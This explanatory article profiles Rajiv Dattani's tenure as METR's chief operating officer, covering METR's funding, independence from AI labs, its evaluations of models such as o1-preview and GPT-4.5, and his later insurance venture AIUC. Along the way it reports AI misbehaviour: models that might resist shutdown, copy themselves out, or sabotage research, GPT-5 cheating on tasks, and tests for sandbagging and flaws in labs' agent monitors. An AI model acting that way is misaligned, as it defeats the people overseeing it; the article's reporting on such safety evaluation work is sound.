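# Rajiv Dattani as chief operating officer of METR

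## METR and the work of its chief operating officer

Rajiv Dattani is a former partner at the consulting firm McKinsey who served as chief operating officer (COO) of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. By July 2025 he had left METR and co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sets a standard for AI agents, audits products against it and arranges insurance for them. METR has published very little about him, so any description of the job must rely on what METR published about itself, including an advertisement for a post that reported to the COO and the officers' titles in a tax filing.

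### From ARC Evals to METR

METR, pronounced "meter", is short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. It began as ARC Evals, a small project inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep future AI systems in line with human interests. Beth Barnes ran the project, and ARC's chief executive, Paul Christiano, advised it. According to her METR staff biography, Barnes previously worked at OpenAI, where she checked code-writing models for signs of misalignment (goals at odds with what people want) before their release.

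The team's early public work, which METR still lists among its research, includes a March 2023 update on evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. According to METR's list of *Updates*, the team announced its plan to leave ARC on 19 September 2023 and its new name on 4 December, when it became a separate nonprofit.

Barnes's team worried that a capable AI system might pursue unintended goals and resist being shut down. So the team tested for what it called autonomous replication, a model's ability to keep itself running on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself.

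In a typical test, the researchers put the model in a loop that repeatedly prompted it for its next action, and gave it tools to run code on a remote server or control a web browser. They then set a task that a self-copying system would need to master, such as installing a good open-source language model on the server. If a proposed action was safe and legal, they carried it out and sent back the result. If it could do harm in the real world, they simulated the result. For instance, an email to a stranger went to a researcher, who replied in the stranger's place. When the model got stuck, the team made small changes to its instructions to see whether it could then continue. Researchers call this elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test.

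In 2023, ARC Evals reported on its home page that no public model seemed capable of even fairly basic steps towards replication. The team acknowledged that this settled little, because it had not yet trained the models further to correct their weaknesses, which might have changed the outcome, and had not completed any evaluation it considered authoritative.

In 2024 METR began to recruit for a new set of tests, on AI research and development. In a talk that October, *METR Updates & Research Directions*, Barnes (2024) said she wanted an evaluation's score to rise as models become more dangerous. She also wanted a given score to have a fixed meaning, which is much harder to achieve, so that a reader could tell from the number alone how worrying a model is and when its developer needs to add safeguards.

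In an interview with a marketing firm, summarised in Pedowitz Group's *Can you actually put a price on the risk of a machine*, Dattani described the resulting measure as the number of hours a person would have needed for the most complex task the model could complete. He said that as models manage tasks of 10, 20 or 40 human hours, the risk grows that they could train their successors with less human involvement.

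### Evaluation, audit and assurance

A score in human hours measures something narrower than most people have in mind when they hear that somebody has "tested" a model. For comparison, when a woman buys a flat in a new building, a laboratory has set fire to a sample of the outer wall and timed how long it held, and an inspector has checked the finished building's walls and exits against the building code. She could not do either herself, so she relies on a certificate when she moves in.

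In AI, a third-party evaluation is one in which a body other than the developer measures what a model can do. In an audit, an outside party with adequate access checks whether something meets stated requirements or whether the claims made for it are true. Assurance is justified confidence that a thing meets a stated standard, for people who cannot check for themselves, such as the buyer of a certified product.

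A test result is of no use to a buyer until someone has decided what result is good enough. Even with a good standard, an auditor can't confirm that it has been met without access to what needs inspecting. In a later podcast interview about AIUC, The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, Dattani said the auditor's question is "Have you met the standards?", which presupposes that standards exist.

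In 2023 ARC Evals had test results but no safety standards to go with them. It was considering writing some, though the team wrote that it was not sure it would go ahead. AI companies would adopt the standards voluntarily and might earn a certificate for meeting them. A model that crossed the autonomous replication threshold would need strong protection against theft, and monitoring good enough to catch unintended actions quickly. It would also have to behave consistently as its users and developers intended, with a low risk of deceiving them.

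METR kept the idea on its home page after the split from ARC, alongside a warning that its methods had "a long way to go" before they could provide "acceptable assurance of safety" for powerful systems. METR gave this warning partly because a test of what a model can do does not measure how well its developer guards it, and METR thought the safety of future systems would depend on both.

### What the COO was responsible for

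Dattani led METR's external partnerships with "labs" (AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic), other evaluators and funders, and he oversaw operations, according to his two-sentence staff biography, METR's *Rajiv Dattani*.

The labs matter most for METR's purpose, because nobody outside a company can test an unreleased model unless the company gives them access. The developers give METR access and free use of their models, but METR accepts no funding from them. In Dattani's time, little of this was governed by fixed rules. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work with the companies as informal pilots. Without a standing agreement, each company decides each time what access to give, so a good deal depends on whoever manages the relationship. METR gave that task to its COO. It has not published an account of any negotiation he led, so how much he personally won or conceded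 is unknown.

The "other evaluators" named in the biography are two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK's AI Security Institute. The word "evaluators" shows that METR counted them as fellow testers of models, and neither had a regulator's power to stop a release. Some of METR's exchange with the American institute was public. In September 2024, METR sent it comments on draft guidance about the misuse of AI models, asking for more on elicitation and on how robust a model's safeguards are. METR's list of updates gives no author for those comments.

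METR's largest funding announcement of 2024 was support from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, in October. It is unusual for a COO to manage outside relationships as well as the back office. The combination looks more like the job of a partner in a consulting firm, who brings in clients and also helps run the firm.

For the operations half of the job the best evidence is a recruitment notice, METR's *Head of Operations*, from a time when METR had about 20 people. The successful candidate would report to the COO and start with one or two full-time staff plus contractors. The work included:

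- finance, meaning payments, payroll and accounting, along with risk management
- hiring for the open posts in the operations team, and settling with the COO and the chief executive how that team should be organised
- finding and managing contractors, for example for cybersecurity, legal compliance or financial audits
- preparing for meetings with funders, labs, governments and METR's board
- one-off projects, such as a fundraising sprint or an overhaul of governance
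- helping to set up new teams, "for example an evaluations execution / auditing team".

METR said robust systems were critical because it saw itself as a trusted third party between the public, governments and the AI companies. The auditing team is the most suggestive item on the list, given what Dattani did next, but METR offered it only as an example of something it might set up. This shows that METR had thought of the idea and that the operations side would have helped to build such a team, but not that METR had one or that Dattani had proposed it. Much of the routine work now falls to a Director of Operations, who oversees finance, people operations and business operations, according to her biography, METR's *Stephanie Palla*.

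METR asked candidates for three or more years as a management consultant, or something equivalent, a background Dattani had himself. METR's biography describes his McKinsey speciality as strategy, risk and regulatory management across industries, most recently in financial services. McKinsey's profile, *Rajiv Dattani*, places him in the London office, advising insurers, asset managers and private-equity firms on strategy, mergers and the overhaul of poorly performing businesses, and does not mention regulation. The two accounts are compatible, since McKinsey wrote for prospective clients and METR for people who care about AI risk. Neither mentions any work on AI. Dattani presumably brought METR experience of dealing with senior executives and some knowledge of how regulated industries handle outside scrutiny.

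Dattani's role was to help keep METR able to test models and to keep AI companies willing to give it access. He did not run the tests himself. Barnes oversaw the technical staff who designed and carried out the evaluations, although Pedowitz Group's introduction to the interview credits the measurements to "Dattani's team". METR also had no say in release decisions, though the introduction presents the interview as an account of "deciding whether a model was too dangerous to release". ARC Evals had argued in 2023 that where a model brings a significant risk of catastrophe, the decision to release it "can't lie only with the company that creates it". That was an argument about what should happen, and the informal pilots that followed gave METR no veto.

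### His dates in office, and who else was COO

METR has not published the exact dates Dattani started and left. Its list of updates includes a notice of another executive's promotion in 2024 but none of Dattani's arrival or departure, so the dates have to be inferred from indirect evidence.

Dattani's McKinsey profile lists a May 2023 article on alternative sources of capital for property and casualty insurers as his latest publication there. He is therefore unlikely to have started at METR before the middle of 2023, though it is possible, since firms can be slow to update such pages. The next dated evidence is METR's tax return for 2024. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, which publishes an extract from the return, lists him as "COO and Treasurer", so he held the post for at least part of that year.

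The same return lists Emma Abele as "CEO/COO" and Barnes as "CTO/CEO". Abele had joined in March 2023 as chief of staff and gradually took over much of the work of growing and managing the team, according to METR's *Emma Abele*, a biography from her time as executive director. She moved from president to executive director on 26 April 2024, and Barnes became head of research. Barnes, the founder, has since become chief executive again. The double titles most likely reflect these moves, with each woman holding one post and then the other, although they could also mean that one person held two posts at once. The return also lists a second treasurer, Kyle Scott, who led the operations team and has since left.

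A mention of "the COO" in a METR document from 2024 could refer to Abele or to Dattani. The recruitment notice, for example, has an August deadline but no year. It mentions a COO, a CEO and a head of research as separate members of the leadership, which fits the summer of 2024, when Abele was running the organisation and Barnes was leading research. The COO would then have been a third person, most likely Dattani. If the notice came from another year, or the titles had already changed, the duties it lists would still be the COO's, but Dattani might not have held the post at the time.

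Abele has been on leave since February 2025 and remains an adviser and board member, according to a later version of METR's *Emma Abele*. Dattani left between February and July 2025, after probably no more than about two years as COO. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. METR's biography of Dattani uses the new name, so somebody at METR edited the page after the change and still listed him as COO. On 23 July 2025, Goldman (2025) wrote in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, a *Fortune* article on the launch of AIUC, that he "was COO of METR".

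## METR's growth and funding

When METR left its parent organization, ARC, it could no longer rely on ARC's budget and had to find its own donors. Dattani was COO while METR looked for this funding. METR wanted to raise the money without taking any from the companies whose models it tested.

### Who pays an evaluator, and who supplies it

An evaluator is financially independent when nobody with a stake in its findings can reward or punish it for them. Payment is a familiar threat to this independence. For example, companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them, so an agency that grades strictly may lose business to a more lenient rival. Even if the issuer never asks for a better grade, the agency knows who pays and can give way on small points, such as how to word a doubtful finding.

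Free supplies can have the same effect. Long tests use many tokens, the fragments of text by which developers measure and charge for use. A company that gives away tokens or access to its models can stop doing so. An evaluator with enough money could buy tokens for a public model, but only Anthropic can provide an unreleased Anthropic model.

METR's donors also have interests. Many presumably give because they fear a catastrophe, and relying on their donations gives METR some reason to keep finding the danger serious. METR's *Why donate?* presents a wide range of independent donors as the safeguard, because METR can carry on if one of them dislikes a finding and stops giving.

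### The 2024 accounts

In 2023 the evaluations team shared ARC's funding with its alignment theory researchers. Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center*, a summary of tax data, lists $10.0 million in revenue and 28 employees for ARC as a whole that year. Founders Pledge gave $1,846,000 specifically for the ARC Evals team.

METR reported revenue of $13,639,155 and expenses of $8,234,524 on its 2024 tax return, according to ProPublica's extract. The difference, $5,404,631, equals its net assets at the end of the year, so METR began 2024 with no net assets on its own books. Contributions made up 99.7% of revenue, and investment income made up the rest. METR reported no program service revenue, the category where a lab's payment for an evaluation would normally appear. This is consistent with METR's statement that it accepts no such payments.

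A grant from ARC, METR's former parent, appears to account for most of the surplus. Kindora's *Alignment Research Center* lists the grant as $4,553,935 and gives its purpose as "program spin-off." Kindora dates it to 2025, but Grantable's *Alignment Research Center*, which uses ARC's 2024 filing, lists a single ARC grant of $4.5 million in 2024, a date that fits the split better. If METR booked the money in 2024, the grant made up a third of its revenue that year, and without it METR's income would have exceeded its expenses by only about $850,000.

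The expenses also need correcting. Six of the eleven paid people named in METR's return also received a total of $457,601 from a related organisation. That organisation was almost certainly ARC, because Grantable shows that ARC paid Kyle Scott $94,127 in 2024, exactly the amount METR's return lists as his pay from a related organisation. ARC most likely kept some of the team on its payroll for the first months of the year. If so, METR's expenses understate the cost of its work by at least 5.6%, unless METR reimbursed ARC.

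The true gap may be larger, because the return lists only officers and the best-paid staff. ARC also paid $122,301 that year to Lucas Sato, a member of technical staff who now works at METR. A reasonable guess for the full cost is about $9 million.

Dattani received $230,384, all of it from METR. This was the second-highest pay on METR's payroll, but the seventh-highest when ARC's payments to his colleagues are included. Nobody named in the return earned more than $270,000 from the two organisations combined.

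Those salaries matter because AI companies recruit from the same small pool. In a fundraising appeal in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR had to compete directly with the labs for staff, and that fundraising limited its recruiting because of the "skyrocketing" pay they offered. Salaries and executive pay already made up about half of METR's expenses in 2024. The labs don't pay METR anything, but whenever they offer researchers more, METR has to raise more money.

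### Canary and the Audacious Project

According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, Audacious Project donors provided about $38 million in October 2024 for Canary, a collaboration between METR and RAND, a policy research nonprofit. About $17 million was for METR, and most of the other $21 million was presumably for RAND. RAND's *Canary* mentions further support for related research from RAND's discretionary funds.

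The $17 million award would last METR about two years at its 2024 rate of spending. It is more than the total contributions METR reported for 2024, so METR must have recorded at least some of it later. Dattani's responsibilities included funders, but in its announcement METR did not credit him or anyone else with winning the award.

The donors behind the Audacious Project include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation. They choose a new group of projects every year, and the 2024 group included Canary, the Great Barrier Reef Foundation and a team of forensic anthropologists from Argentina. METR came from a different background, AI safety, where much of the money has come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good and has long worried about AI. One reader who replied to Barnes's appeal took the award as a sign that METR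 could raise money outside that movement.

Under Canary, RAND concentrated on misuse, such as help with a biological attack, and METR on what AI systems might do when acting on their own. According to the Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024), the aim was that by 2027 any new AI system could undergo rigorous safety evaluations before its release. The partners would improve evaluation methods, test systems for dangerous capabilities and share their findings with policymakers.

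The plan was only to "enable" testing. Money could pay for better tests and for people to run them, but it could not make a developer give them access to its models. In January 2025, three months after the award, METR published an argument that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage the risk, because a model can be dangerous while its developer is still using it internally. Canary could therefore meet its target in full without reducing that danger.

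### Rules on lab money, tokens and conflicts of interest

METR relies on donors rather than AI labs for funding. Its donors include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute, also a METR partner. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office.

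METR has tightened its rule on gifts from people who work at the labs. In her appeal, which is from 2025 judging by the replies, Barnes said METR was open to donations from individual lab employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier AI company makes or directs. It adopted this stricter rule after Barnes's post and probably after Dattani left. Under the old rule, lab employees could in principle have supplied nearly half of METR's income, which would have made its ban on company money look weak.

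Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, still accepts donations from employees of AI companies. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that OpenAI employees supplied 6% of its revenue in 2025 and Anthropic employees 32%. METR's ban on such donations is the stronger protection, though Transluce's published figures let outsiders judge how much the donations might matter.

METR has no equivalent ban on free tokens. It uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from the companies for evaluations, research and engineering, without putting a value on them. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens are the main thing the labs sell, so refusing cash while accepting tokens worth millions of dollars does not make METR independent. The objection is partly fair. The tokens save METR money it would otherwise have to raise, but they are less of a temptation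 than cash because METR can't pay salaries with them. METR could answer much of the criticism by publishing their value or by paying for its use of public models.

METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest that involve people where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, quotes the test in METR's policy. Staff write down every potential conflict of the people working on a risk assessment and how those people contributed. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read all of it would trust the assessment materially less. The test is demanding, but METR's own staff apply it. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public, which would at least let someone outside METR judge them.

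Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. In September 2026, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the top companies. One example concerned METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, the former head of ARC, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small, and that people from the labs are well suited to evaluating models.

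Bak-Coleman cites Dattani as one example of the overlap, describing him as a METR board member who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Dattani therefore helps govern an evaluator while running AIUC, which earns income from the companies it certifies. This is not evidence that he has influenced any METR finding. Still, the passage Bak-Coleman quotes covers staff who work on an assessment, whereas Transluce's policy explicitly requires board members to report a conflict if they carry out or oversee an evaluation.

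Bak-Coleman's larger complaint is that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that fund the evaluators. He asks how people would react if a similar chain connected oil companies to an environmental inspector. Gyges claims more specifically that $10 million of METR's recent funding came through a RAND programme paid for by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders hold shares in Anthropic. METR's list of donors names neither RAND nor Coefficient Giving, though it ends with "many others", and Gyges admits to having no proof that anyone intended the money for METR from the start. Even if the claim is right, a donor two steps away has much less hold over METR than a paying client would. That doesn't settle Bak-Coleman's question of whether the public will trust the arrangement, since people may distrust it even if no donor ever interferes.

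### What METR still needs from the companies

The best evidence of pressure on METR comes from its own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models for the report. None of them could veto the public report, but each could withdraw without explanation before approving the use of its private information. In a footnote, METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had affected both the design of the exercise and its judgement along the way.

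METR set a relatively high bar for challenging the companies' redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and the omissions it describes are modest. But the companies had not paid METR, and it still made the kind of small concessions that a paying client can obtain without asking.

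In 2026, however, METR published accounts of how its staff had tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents and had found new vulnerabilities in both. An evaluator concerned only with pleasing those companies would be unlikely to have published this. METR's dependence on access seems to affect its tone and its treatment of marginal claims more than its main findings, although outsiders cannot check what it left out.

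Refusing money from the labs gives METR one less reason to please them, but METR still needs them for access. This was the part of METR's independence that Dattani handled most directly.

### Growth since Dattani left

METR has grown from about 20 people, probably in mid-2024, to 27 technical and six operations staff, plus leadership and policy staff. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits donors with making the year's hiring possible, including that of "an experienced COO" in Dattani's old post. Gyges still considers METR far too small, because Anthropic employs thousands of people and only some of METR's staff work on evaluations.

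METR's funding has grown faster than its staff. In late 2025, METR asked in its *Progress Report* (2025) for about $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026: assessing risk across the industry, measuring what models can do, and studying how well automated monitors catch bad behaviour. On 14 August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, nearly five times the total it had requested and more than four times its share of the Canary award. Donors may spread their payments of the committed money over several years. METR plans to spend it on the same three lines of work, as well as investigating AI incidents and tracking how far AI systems have begun to improve themselves.

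## What METR's evaluations for AI companies could establish

A company that lets METR test a model decides how long the test lasts, which version METR sees and, in some cases, what METR may publish. Those terms limit what a result can prove, however good the tests are. METR described these limits in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, which it posted because people had begun to think METR was an auditor.

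### Four tests from METR's statement on auditing

In the statement, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, the models its staff examined in early 2023. Its reasons supply four tests for any outside evaluation:

- Does the evaluator have enough access? OpenAI gave the team early versions of GPT-4, but not the final one, and did not let it fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks).
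- Is the evaluator free to publish? The 2023 work fell under a non-disclosure agreement, and the team had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found.
- Does the result formally count in the decision to release the model? Nobody had agreed that it would.
- Would the arrangement survive if the company stopped wanting it? METR had no formal arrangement or access commitment from any developer.

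The gap in access was serious because the released GPT-4 could handle longer texts and solve problems better than the versions the team had tried. Both abilities affect whether a model can act on its own. OpenAI conceded in its report on GPT-4 that the team would need to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the risk.

METR posted the statement in the first five months of 2024. A comment on the forum LessWrong linked to it on 31 May, and the forum scheduled it for its yearly review of posts from 2024. Dattani may have joined METR after it was posted, and there is no sign that he wrote it, but it describes the position he inherited or helped to shape.

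In 2024, METR's priority was the science of evaluation, and it hoped to design tests that a government, a lab's own staff or another nonprofit could run. It did not say that it wanted to become an auditor. The first factor it listed in deciding whether to do more third-party evaluation was whether governments would mandate access. METR has since built up official ties. It belongs to California's Cybersecurity Task Force and to a consortium set up around the American AI Safety Institute, and it works with the British institute and the European AI Office. These ties let it advise governments, but its access to the labs still depends on an agreement with each company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all taken part in its pilot risk assessments.

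### The evaluation of o1-preview

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first public model trained to reason at length before answering. METR, where Dattani was probably COO at the time, published its evaluation the same day. It had tested o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini, on two sets of tasks. One set measured autonomy, meaning how well a model can carry out a job on a computer by itself, and the other measured ability in AI research and development. METR found that neither model did better than the best public model it had already evaluated, but said it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

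To compare models with people on research tasks, METR designed seven realistic machine-learning problems. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts at them under conditions equivalent to those for the AI agents. METR let each agent try several times and kept its best score, which is reasonable because anyone using an agent could do the same. It also tried two scaffolds, the software that lets a model run code and act on the results. In METR's fuller study of these problems, which covered o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every agent beat the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts overtook the best agent, and they continued to improve with more time. The two-hour scores alone would therefore make AI research look much closer to automation than the eight-hour scores do.

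To "upper-bound" a model is to show that its abilities don't exceed a certain level. This is much harder than showing that it can do something, because a model that fails a test might pass with better tools or instructions. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, said at a conference in October 2026 that a better harness (or scaffold) could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). One remedy is to give evaluators an advantage over the model's eventual users, such as a version that has not been trained to refuse requests, or permission to fine-tune it. If the model still fails, ordinary users probably won't do better. Companies have seldom given outside testers much of an advantage.

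The o1-preview evaluation only partly passes on access. METR had enough access to run both sets of tasks and compare the results with those of other models, but not enough to determine the limit of the model's capabilities, which is what someone worried about catastrophe most wants to know.

The evaluation looks better on publication, since METR published its own account under its own name, but this is only limited evidence that METR had a right to publish. METR also published an update on GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, when, by its own later account, it had no right to disclose its findings. Until a finding embarrasses the company, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether an evaluator has a right to publish or the company is simply content with what the evaluator wants to publish.

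There is also no sign that the result had a formal role in OpenAI's decision, or that OpenAI had committed to giving METR the next model. METR's results were still useful because they gave outsiders a source other than OpenAI's own staff for comparing the model with existing ones. METR was also open about how much the comparison left unsettled.

### GPT-4.5 and the decision to release

METR's evaluation of GPT-4.5 appeared on 27 February 2025, towards the end of Dattani's time there. According to METR's account, archived on the Longterm Wiki website, OpenAI gave METR a checkpoint (a version saved before the model was finished) one week before the release. OpenAI also supplied some background and technical information to help with the tests.

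The extra information was an improvement on 2023, because an evaluator who knows something about how a company built a model can better judge whether a low score is believable. But METR again tested a different version from the one the public would get, almost two years after OpenAI had named this as a weakness of the GPT-4 work. METR also had only a week, so if it had found something alarming on the fifth day, it would have had two days to check the finding and persuade OpenAI to change its plans.

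OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical for risk. Under the rule in its system card for GPT-4.5, it could release only a model that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place. METR measured some of what a model could do and could report its findings, which OpenAI could take into account, but the rule did not require METR's agreement. OpenAI decided whether to release the model, so the marketing firm that interviewed Dattani was wrong to credit him with release decisions.

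METR had some indirect influence on rules of this kind. METR said in its *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a submission to the US government, that it had advised many of the leading developers on frameworks for strengthening their safeguards as risks grow. This advice may well have affected more releases than any single test, though the companies were free to ignore it.

METR could evaluate models that anyone can download without asking the developer's permission. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists thirteen evaluations published between March 2023 and November 2025. Ten involved the developer. The other three covered models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba (the maker of Qwen), with no company involvement. METR didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation to test DeepSeek-V3 in February 2025, but the model was already public, so no result could have delayed its release.

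### Why testing before release is not enough

Under the second part of OpenAI's rule, a model that scored "high" could not go on sale, but OpenAI could continue to develop it. A month before the GPT-4.5 evaluation, METR had argued that a model in this position might already endanger the public.

METR compared powerful AI models with ordinary products. A carmaker crash-tests a car before selling it because the car mainly endangers people who will drive it or meet it on the road. A powerful AI model can harm outsiders while it is still on the company's servers. Thieves might steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An employee might misuse the model while no one outside the company knows it exists. The model might also pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company, and this could begin during training. Testing a model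 shortly before release is too late to address these risks.

METR added that training is harder to undo than release. A company can withdraw a model from the public and stop its own staff from using it, but as long as it keeps the weights, somebody can steal them. METR therefore wanted companies to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to test for dangerous capabilities before their staff used it widely. It also asked for better protection of the weights, monitoring of internal use, public policies on disclosure and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

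If a model can do little harm no matter who uses it, testing it late poses almost no risk to the public. Late testing matters more as models become able to do AI research or help build weapons, and METR was designing its tests for these cases.

METR wanted companies to keep testing models before release, which it called "likely a necessary measure". These tests can still prevent harm by outside users, such as criminals who would use a model to break into computers. They also inform the public, which METR now describes as its purpose. Each company's next model is usually stronger than its last, so a series of published results gives outsiders some idea of what the companies are probably using internally.

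Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that detailed public reports let rival companies copy safety methods that they could not easily share in private. Cotra adds that such reports bring in scientists who don't profit from faster development and let readers judge whether the evaluators are competent.

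This is a good reason to run the tests and publish them, but it does not resolve METR's complaint about timing. Companies often keep a model secret until they launch it. If METR's report comes out on launch day, the public learns about the risk only after being exposed to it for as long as the model was in internal use.

### From testing models to reviewing a company's case

After Dattani left, METR began asking companies for evidence that tests alone could not provide. For its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. METR also had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning. The system found many cases of cheating on the tasks, but the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming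 on purpose.

In October 2025 METR reviewed a written argument by Anthropic that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic shared an unredacted draft. METR had more access for this review than for any earlier evaluation, and it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

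This kind of review resembles an audit more than a capability test does, because the company has made claims to check. It can also cover safeguards and internal use. Its weakness is that the company selects most of the evidence. Cotra thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators would do more good by producing new evidence.

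Reviews can nevertheless lead a company to improve its case. In May 2026 METR published two versions of a review of Anthropic's February risk report, which covered the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models would automate research. The second version addressed changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Anthropic was apparently willing to revise its argument in response to outside criticism, though METR could not have forced it to.

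The *Frontier Risk Report* of 2026 addressed METR's argument of January 2025 more directly. For four weeks from 16 February, METR assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies took part voluntarily and had the right to withdraw. This made the arrangement least dependable for the company with the worst evidence, which would have had the most reason to withdraw even though the public most needed to know about its risks.

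### Where things stood in late 2026

METR still tests models before release. In June 2026 METR gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research problem. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

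METR could not put an upper bound on Mythos 5 either, 21 months after it had reported the same difficulty with o1-preview. This time it explained that it did not have enough hard tasks ready. It relied partly on the trend from earlier models and on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, and said that a more confident judgement would need more time, tests and information. As models improve, an evaluator that runs out of hard tasks must depend more on what the developer tells it.

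In October METR published a short *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered Anthropic's August report. The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

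METR based the review solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR published serious criticism without changing any of its conclusions.

On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced much deeper access. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic gave up its veto over findings but could require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and would decide which information fell into those categories.

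METR published the first results on 5 November. It agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Such a finding is useful to outsiders because it concerns whether a company has correctly applied its own warning system.

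METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it described the kinds of evidence that were missing. But much of the redacted material could be interpreted in more than one way, so outsiders had to trust METR's interpretation on the points they would most have wanted to check. Deeper access gives an evaluator more evidence, but also more that the company wants to keep from its competitors. By the standard Cotra proposes, this assessment was a step back from METR's best work, even though METR had seen far more.

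The arrangement also depends on Anthropic's continued consent. Anthropic compares METR's evaluators to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges rightly objects that bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't opt out of them, whereas Anthropic can send METR away. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, so ending the arrangement would be awkward, but METR could not prevent it. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their access and independence.

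## Dattani's later case for standards, audits and insurance

AI companies work with METR voluntarily, whereas Dattani's next organisation, AIUC, relies on pressure from customers. For example, a bank may refuse to buy an AI agent, software that takes actions by itself, until an outsider has checked it.

Dattani founded AIUC, which launched in July 2025, with Rune Kvist and Brandon Wang. Kvist, the chief executive, was Anthropic's first product hire, according to Fortune. Wang, the chief technology officer, had started a consumer underwriting business (Insurance Journal, 2025). Their standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. A certificate lasts a year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. AIUC also arranges insurance as a managing general agent, a firm that designs and prices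 policies for the insurers that carry the risk.

According to Pedowitz Group, Dattani left evaluation because he believes that markets usually identify and price a new risk before regulators catch up, and that insurers have both the motive and the money to lead. This is a reason to go into insurance, and it reveals little about METR. He didn't mention METR in his fullest account of AIUC, a joint interview with Kvist on The Cognitive Revolution in November 2025, so any lesson he took from METR can only be inferred. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, disclosed that he had invested in AIUC, but he still asked the founders about several of the main objections.

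### Checking a company's claims

Dattani said that for almost every valuable use of AI, buyers need a test by somebody "who is not just marking their own homework". A written standard isn't enough, because a company can declare that it complies, which leaves what he called "a trust gap" that an auditor is supposed to close. In practice, a bank considering a customer-support agent asks the vendor for its AIUC-1 report to see what stops the agent from leaking data or inventing answers.

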